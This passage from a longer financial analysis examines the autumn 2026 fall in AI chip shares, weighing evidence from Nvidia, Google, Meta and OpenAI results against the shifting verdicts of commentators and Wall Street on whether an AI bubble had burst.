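Those totals imply that growth would slow from 96% in 2026 to 52% in 2027, though the yearly increase in dollars would hardly change, from $386 billion to about $410 billion. Chipmakers' shares depend on how fast orders grow, and that growth would slow sharply even as orders reached a record.

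The chip index fell 6.7% on 22 October, the day after Meta reported its results and raised the bottom of its spending range, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). Angelo Kourkafas, a strategist at the investment firm Edward Jones, said investors were weighing the cost of AI infrastructure against uncertainty about when it would pay off. Meta had said that its AI projects would take longer to earn a return than its core business. In July, by contrast, a larger spending plan from Meta had helped to lift chip shares.

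### Nvidia's sales

The pseudonymous newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is 42% more than the $81.6 billion quarter Wang and Chen cited in May. The period began in late July, around the time of the collapse in Seoul, and included the eight losing sessions in October. Customers clearly kept taking delivery of chips throughout.

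Deliveries are a late indicator, however, because customers often order AI chips months in advance. If in October a hyperscaler had cancelled its orders for the following summer, Nvidia would still have reported a strong quarter.

Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data end in mid-2026, so they cover demand before the shares fell.

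Computing power can also grow much faster than chipmakers' revenue. If a new chip does 50% more work than the old one at the same price, and customers buy the same number of chips, they get 50% more computing power while the chipmaker's revenue stays the same. Rapid growth in computing power is therefore good evidence that the build-out continued, but much weaker evidence that chip shares were worth their June prices.

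### Nvidia's late accounts

On 4 December Nvidia notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its full quarterly report on time. It had not missed a quarterly deadline since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). On 1 December Colette Kress had told a conference that the report was well on its way to completion.

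Nvidia blamed the delay partly on an investigation that its board had begun on 8 November into the relationship that led to Jensen Huang's brief departure, and into whether anyone had broken export rules. Combs (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* that Huang's testimony to Congress also contributed.

The company also admitted to material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning gaps serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. Senior managers had not disclosed relationships that Nvidia's conflict-of-interest policy required them to report, and employees had failed to pass hotline reports on to more senior staff.

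Nvidia therefore told investors to stop relying on its earlier conclusions about these controls for the financial year to January 2026 and the following two quarters. The opinion on the controls from PwC, Nvidia's auditor, no longer holds either, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

Nvidia withdrew its conclusions about controls, not its revenue figures, and weak controls do not mean that sales were false. But it was also rechecking whether some shipments in Taiwan had complied with American rules, and whether that affected its accounts. Even if it had to remove 5% of the quarter's sales, about $110 billion would remain, 35% more than in the quarter Wang and Chen cited. The late filing is a good reason to worry about how Nvidia is run, but it gives little reason to think that demand for chips had collapsed.

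### Google's customers

Google Cloud provides the best evidence that customers were paying for this computing power. Its revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth in the first quarter was 63%. Operating profit roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, so the growth did not come simply from selling below cost.

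Part of that growth came from selling hardware. Alphabet described sales of complete systems of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, as a "meaningful contributor" to the growth in cloud revenue. When another company buys a TPU system for its data centre, Google records revenue and the buyer records capital spending. Such a purchase reflects the buyer's expectation of demand for AI, so it is less reassuring than a payment from a bank or hospital already using it.

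Advertisers still provided almost all of Meta's extra revenue. In the second quarter, the company showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad, and revenue rose 28%. Meta credits AI with making its apps more engaging and improving its recommendations, but its accounts don't show how much advertisers would have spent without AI.

Meta's costs grew faster than its revenue in the same quarter. Its expenses rose 55%, or 42% without legal charges and redundancy payments, and its operating margin fell from 43% to 31%. AI may still be a good investment for Meta, because it is paying now for equipment that it expects to use for years.

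### OpenAI's revenue stops growing

Silicon Data's index of customer spending on AI usage dropped nearly 20% from May to June, before chip shares fell in July.

Spending on AI can fall even as people use more of it, if the price drops enough. For example, if customers used 25% more AI and the price fell 36%, they would spend 20% less. Customers would benefit and data centres could be busier, but AI companies would have less money to pay for the data centres.

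The news about OpenAI was more worrying. It ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Ehsan cites through CNBC. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI was taking in a little over $4 billion a month. The annualised figure had barely changed in two months and was almost 20% below the company's internal target, which must have been about $62 billion.

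OpenAI's revenue was steady at $50 billion, and its existing customers were evidently still paying. But the company had planned for growth, and if its revenue stays flat, it will struggle to use and pay for the Ohio site it leased with Nvidia's backing.

OpenAI might have been losing customers to competitors such as Google, whose cloud business was growing rapidly and whose Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. In that case, total demand for AI could still have been rising, and other companies would have taken the chips OpenAI didn't need.

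A gloomier possibility is that the whole market slowed after Google's strong quarter. Google's figures end on 30 September, so they would not show a slowdown during OpenAI's flat spell in October and November. Fourth-quarter results from the cloud companies should help settle this, because a general slowdown would affect them too.

### How much revenue would be enough?

Landoni and Wang estimate that the hyperscalers need about $293 billion of AI revenue a year just to cover depreciation on what they planned to buy in 2026. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's $50 billion is about 17% of that. Google Cloud's revenue is about $123 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, but much of this comes from ordinary cloud services.

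Adding such figures together would count some of the money twice. Suppose a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays $60 of it to a hyperscaler for computing power. The two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but the customer paid only $100.

The test is also unfair to companies growing quickly. A data centre that opens in December 2026 has earned nothing yet, and its owner expects most of its income in later years. High spending in 2026 doesn't show whether that income will arrive. Capacity that looks excessive at first may soon be full if AI revenue doubles every year, but it will lose money if revenue stays flat for long.

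### Spending more cash than they earned

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter but had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. Profit can exceed free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment during the quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. That charge was already 49% higher than a year earlier and will keep rising as more of the new equipment enters service.

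Alphabet's cash shortfall somewhat overstates the strain. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion during the quarter, whereas they added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Over nine months, its cash from operations rose by 13%. But free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet still has to spend at least another $63 billion by the end of December.

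Alphabet's cash from operations covered 82% of its capital spending in the quarter. Meta's covered about 94%, but its free cash flow also turned negative, falling to −$2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Both companies had to fund the rest of their capital spending with savings or outside money.

Both companies had raised far more than they immediately needed. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, which took its long-term debt to $83.7 billion, and held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. Both had also stopped buying back their own shares. Meta spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026.

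Borrowing is still a comfortable way to fund the AI boom. If Alphabet paid 5.5% on its new notes, somewhat more than the US government paid to borrow for ten years, the interest would be about $1.6 billion a year, compared with an operating profit of $40.6 billion in a single quarter.

CoreWeave was in a far weaker position, with an interest bill five times its adjusted operating profit. Debt trouble would therefore probably appear first among the smaller companies that rent out computing power, even if the largest spenders had made the same mistake about demand.

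By October, companies had issued $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, equal to over 60% of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for the year. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so the percentage is not the share of the AI buildout that debt paid for.

### The American economy in the third quarter

Despite the fall in chip shares, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment.

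Those figures cover July's fall in chip shares but not the much wider losses of the autumn. They also count investment when companies make it, whether or not it later earns a return. An American-built data centre adds the same amount to economic output during construction whether customers have already booked every machine or it will stand empty. Imported chips add nothing directly, because statisticians subtract imports from the total.

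Spending on data centres has to keep rising to keep adding to economic growth. If the four hyperscalers spent $740 billion in 2026 and the same amount in 2027, construction sites would stay busy and Nvidia would still receive large orders, but the build-out would no longer directly raise the economy's growth rate.

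## How the same outlets and Wall Street judged the matter in the autumn

3DNews had earlier relayed the view that talk of an AI crash was premature, but by late November it was reporting that one AI bubble had already burst. Sify had published an article by a different writer that was much more doubtful than Bordoloi's. MacroBusiness had dropped its July verdict within a week and changed direction several times since. Professional investors were still divided, and were now arguing about an election and new company results as well as share prices.

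### MacroBusiness after "It's done"

The verdict that the bubble had burst lasted five days. On 31 July, MacroBusiness' *The AI dead cat arrives* (2026) quoted The Market Ear (TME), which argued that most of the forced selling was over and a rebound had become much easier. Traders call a brief recovery during a longer fall a dead-cat bounce, so the headline was still consistent with a burst bubble. But on 4 August, as the chip index jumped 6%, Llewellyn-Smith gave up the verdict with a joke about calling the top of a bubble.

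For the next two months he wrote as though the bubble had not yet burst. MacroBusiness' *Robots chase pennies under the steamroller* (2026), from 14 August, quoted TME's view that the Magnificent Seven were neither crowded nor expensive by past standards. Five days later a MacroBusiness headline predicted that AI would crash, while TME wrote underneath that the market "isn't breaking". MacroBusiness' *Iran is coming for the AI bubble* (2026) reported on 22 August that momentum "refuses to die", and MacroBusiness' *The bull case returns* (2026) gave reasons for technology shares to rise. On 11 October, midway through the chip index's eight losing sessions, MacroBusiness' *AI bubble engulfs all* (2026) described AI as dominating American share returns, profit growth and investment.

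Two weeks later, on 26 October, he treated the crash as a fact in MacroBusiness' *Is the AI crash over?* (2026). The chip index closed that week at 10,689 and then lost another 21% by 20 November.

His November headlines changed even faster. On the 12th, MacroBusiness' *Buy AI humiliation* (2026) reported that investors had gone from panic selling to buying for fear of missing out. Anyone who bought at the next day's close lost 17% in a week. On the 16th, MacroBusiness' *Tech wrecked, everything next* (2026) reported that investors' technology holdings had shrunk to their lowest level in a decade. MacroBusiness' *AI goodbye!* (2026), from the same day, came closest to repeating the July verdict but, like the July article, its introduction did not match the text it quoted. Llewellyn-Smith introduced TME's text as "doom", although TME also argued that chip share prices already allowed for a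 disaster in profits and that bets against the market had become extreme, both of which often come before a rebound.

The one important event between the 12th and the 16th was Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Otherwise, these articles open mostly with how investors had placed their money, which changes whenever prices do.

### 3DNews and Sify grow more doubtful

On 17 October, the day after the eighth losing session, 3DNews wrote that the AI bubble was deflating, but also quoted analysts who again called talk of a crash premature. Five weeks later the chip index had fallen far enough to meet Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, so the analysts' assurance was of little use to readers, even if "premature" meant only "not yet".

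In *AI's Trillion-Dollar Reality Check*, published by Sify on 10 November, Nigel Pereira (2026) took up the question of who was making money from AI, which Bordoloi had mostly set aside in July. The article is chiefly about China, where Pereira found that AI sales were not keeping up with spending on chips and data centres. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology and chip companies, had fallen 40% in four months, wiping out about $480 billion of market value. Pereira also cited reports that China's AI bubble had burst.

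Pereira and Bordoloi both wrote about shortages but drew different conclusions. Bordoloi saw rationed computing power as a sign that the boom would last. Pereira noted that the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon had raised some prices because memory was scarce, and treated this as another cost for an industry struggling to make a profit. Both readings can be right, because a shortage means customers want more chips than factories can make, but it also increases the revenue that AI services must eventually earn.

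The article doesn't retract Bordoloi's. He mainly forecast that companies would keep building for perhaps another decade, which one bad autumn for shares can't refute, and he had also expected a massive correction. But Sify had become willing to publish doubts about demand for data centres. Its owner benefits from that demand, so such doubts are somewhat more credible on Sify than another optimistic forecast would be.

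### A small bubble inside a larger one

On 23 November, 3DNews reported on a Wall Street Journal column from the day before, *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026). The column compared the falls in 2000 and 2026 of seven technology companies that were prominent in the dot-com era and still exist.

| Company | Fall from the high to the end of 2000 | Fall from the high to November 2026 |
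|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Simple average | 52% | 51% |

The averages, which are not in the column, are almost identical. James Mackintosh concluded that no one could tell from these figures alone which of the two falls was a burst bubble. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, losing almost 15% between its 2000 high and the end of that year, and 12% from its 2026 high by the time of the column. In both years investors moved into safer businesses. Shares in utilities and makers of household goods rose more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares had gained 24% since late April 2026.

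The comparison leaves out the dot-com companies that went bankrupt, so it understates the damage in 2000 and makes 2026 look more like it than it was. But the 2000 figures also stop partway through the collapse, before the Nasdaq lost another 55%, so if 2026 were a repeat, the worst would still be ahead.

Some of the 2026 falls also had little to do with demand for AI chips. Intel lost 29% on 30 October, its worst day on record, after forecasting a long slowdown in personal computer sales, according to *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026). The AI boom had raised memory prices enough to hurt the computer market, so Intel's 64% fall partly reflects damage from the boom rather than its end. Oracle had been falling for much longer than the chip index. By 17 November it was about 65% below its 2025 high, 金融界 reported.

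Mackintosh was nevertheless certain that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their chips had burst. 부산일보's *AI주 급락, 2000년 닷컴버블 붕괴와 닮았다* (2026), a Korean summary of the column, lists the evidence. Micron rose almost fourfold in three months, then lost more than half its value. The chip sector doubled, then fell 43%. CoreWeave more than quadrupled after its 2025 listing, then fell back to where it started. He regarded South Korea as the model case because its memory shares had drawn in small investors using borrowed money before collapsing.

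This is close to the view that Llewellyn-Smith published in July and then dropped, that the bubble was in the chips. Mackintosh also includes companies that own data centres, such as CoreWeave. But a steep rise followed by a steep fall doesn't by itself prove that the peak price was unreasonable. A share that quadruples and then loses 53%, roughly as Micron did, is still worth 88% more than at the start. CoreWeave is a better example of a bubble, because it lost its entire gain.

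The larger bubble would be in AI investment as a whole. Mackintosh didn't claim to know whether it was deflating, but he found the idea disturbingly plausible. He worried mainly that AI companies finance one another. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion a year in AI start-ups. They spend it renting computing power from a data-centre owner, who spends half the rent on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's shares fall and it halves its investments, the start-ups rent $5 billion less and the owner orders $2.5 billion less in chips. Nvidia's sales forecast drops, its shares fall again, and it has another reason to invest less. Lenders can make this worse by refusing to replace the lost funding.

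In mid-November it seemed possible that Nvidia would cut back its financing of AI start-ups. *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) called Nvidia the "bank" behind the boom and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Colette Kress, then running the company, was expected to rein in its deals. Huang's return a week later weakened this argument, but the start-ups still depended on Nvidia, their supplier, being willing to finance them.

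Mackintosh also pointed out a large difference from 2000. The dot-com bust led to a recession, which hurt companies unconnected with the internet and helped cause another deep sell-off in 2001. No recession had followed the fall in AI shares by November 2026.

### Those who thought the AI trade was over

Deutsche Bank made the best-timed call of the autumn. On 9 October a team led by strategist Binky Chadha cut technology shares from "overweight" to "neutral", advising clients to no longer hold more of them than the market index does. TME, quoted by MacroBusiness, gives the reasons as a poor balance of risk and reward and the danger of a sharp reversal. By 26 October the largest technology and growth shares had fallen 7%. Chip shares were already falling at the time of the downgrade, but the S&P 500 had set a record three days earlier, so most investors still had time to act. The downgrade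 was a short-term judgement about prices, which Deutsche Bank could have made without believing that there was a bubble.

On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, Citrini Research, an independent firm known for reports on investment themes, declared "the end of the AI trade as we know it" and predicted that growth in capital spending had peaked. According to MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026), Citrini put the hyperscalers' spending at a yearly rate of almost $1 trillion and the recurring revenue of the whole AI business at about a fifth of that. It argued that revenue would probably have to rise and spending growth slow, because the hyperscalers can raise only so much from investors.

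Citrini also expected the election to make data centres harder and more expensive to build. It worried about a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggested that customers saw their models as interchangeable. If two companies sell much the same thing, each has to match the other's price cuts, and most of the benefit of better technology goes to customers.

The chip index lost 12.25% the next day. Citrini's advice had been more selective than selling everything connected with AI. One of its suggestions was to buy Nvidia and sell AMD short, a trade that gains if Nvidia does better than AMD, even when both fall. An investor who put $100 on each side on the evening of the 4th lost $9.30 on Nvidia the next day and made $17.30 on AMD. The trade became riskier later in the month, when Nvidia's own troubles began.

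Stephen Roach, an economist and former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, was more pessimistic about the boom as a whole. *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026) uses an estimate that planned data centres would cost about $10 trillion by 2032, or 3.6% of American GDP over that period. Five earlier building booms (canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms) averaged 1.1%. Roach concluded that the planned boom "won't happen". If he is right, chipmakers will lose many expected orders, but hyperscalers will avoid wasting money on data centres nobody needs. Writing on 25 November, after the chip index had crossed the 40% line, he still described the AI bust as "coming".

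### Those who expected a recovery

Goldman Sachs thought sentiment had swung too far. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) collected other views after the sell-off of 5 November. Jim Cramer, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, rejected the comparison with 2000, when investors had bid up hundreds of worthless companies. He called Nvidia a bargain at less than 12 times the following year's expected profit.

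Nvidia had closed at about $182 that day, so Cramer's figure implies expected profit of at least $15 a share. By 20 November the shares had fallen 31%, to only about eight times that forecast. As with Micron in June, they were cheap only if the forecast was right.

Cramer's CNBC colleague Melissa Lee argued that markets "die in euphoria, not on skepticism", and the mood was already sceptical. That is a reasonable rule for spotting a peak but less helpful afterwards, since dot-com shares kept falling long after the euphoria had gone.

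Liz Ann Sonders of Charles Schwab took comfort from the rest of the market. About 75% of S&P 500 companies had beaten the index over the past month, up from 17% a few weeks earlier. But most companies can beat an index without rising if its biggest members fall. If nine small companies stand still and one giant drops 10%, all nine beat the index. Two weeks later, more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell on a single day.

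Two other people in Thoelcke's article disagreed about how quickly the spending could stop. The economic analyst Skanda Amarnath thought AI investment was "on or off", and that housing or any other industry would struggle to replace it. He put spending on computer hardware, software and industrial equipment that is sensitive to AI at close to 8% of GDP, and still described the period as a boom. Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining for Wells Fargo, considered current data-centre spending "pretty sticky" and expected the real test in 2028. The commitments in Alphabet's October filing support Tanners's view for the next year or two, but don't rule out a sudden stop after that.

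Huang's resignation prompted another round of verdicts. On 16 November Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that the bubble finally seemed to have popped. He also cited an "obituary" in the newsletter Stratechery that declared Huang's downfall the end of the AI bubble. The next day, Thompson (2026) began his answer to the title question of *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* with "No!"

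| Date | Judgement | What prices did next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Deutsche Bank: cut technology to neutral | The largest technology and growth shares fell 7% by 26 October |
| 4 November | Citrini: spending growth has peaked | The chip index lost 12.25% the next day |
| 5 November | Cramer: Nvidia is a bargain | Nvidia fell 31% by 20 November |
| 16 November | Marcus: the bubble seems to have popped | The chip index fell 17% from its previous close by 20 November, and was still 8% down on 4 December |
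| 22 November | Mackintosh: a mini-bubble has burst | The chip index rose 14% the next day, and was 11% up on 4 December |
| 25 November | Roach: the bust is still coming | The chip index was 6% above its previous close on 4 December |

The pessimists did better until 20 November and worse afterwards. Mackintosh's column came out two days after the chip index's lowest close of the autumn, and MacroBusiness had published "It's done" within hours of the lowest close of the summer. Both pieces appeared near a low partly because a steep fall prompts editors and readers to ask whether a bubble has burst. As in August, the rebound was poor evidence against the verdict.

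### Did new facts or lower prices change people's minds?

Llewellyn-Smith is the clearest case of opinion following prices, since he withdrew his verdict during a rally. On 27 August, MacroBusiness' *Is AI glutted?* (2026) quoted TME's observation that chip shares were weak while the building of AI infrastructure remained "remarkably strong". By then TME had also noticed that prices for AI usage had collapsed. Citrini cited the price war as a reason for pessimism in November, but it was already publicly known in August and September, when the chip index held on to its gains.

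In late October, the Wall Street Journal (Lang and Uberti) reported that Amazon's free cash flow had plunged and its revenue had missed forecasts. Alphabet's search-advertising business had slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode. Alphabet's shares fell 13% the next day, their worst day on record.

Google's cloud revenue had doubled in the same quarter. In July, rapid cloud growth at Microsoft had been enough to lift the whole chip sector, but now investors paid more attention to the bad news. This was sensible because search advertising helps pay for Alphabet's data centres. Roach noted that the company's net borrowing had risen to more than $75 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from about $11 billion a year earlier. Yet search growth had slowed partly because people were using AI more, in a form that earned Google less money, so the slowdown was hardly a sign of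 weak demand for AI.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that month showed rapidly growing revenue, which briefly revived enthusiasm for AI shares. Nvidia's shares rose about 5% after hours on its November results, but the gain soon faded. Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, warned on 18 November that strong demand, heavy spending and rising profits did not mean the danger had passed, 金融界 reported. Investors had found the same things reassuring early in the dot-com bust.

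Most of the new reasons for pessimism therefore concerned the cost of AI, who would finance it and whether voters would allow the data centres, and few concerned customers using AI less. The most direct evidence of weak demand, the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, came out on 4 December, after all these judgements.
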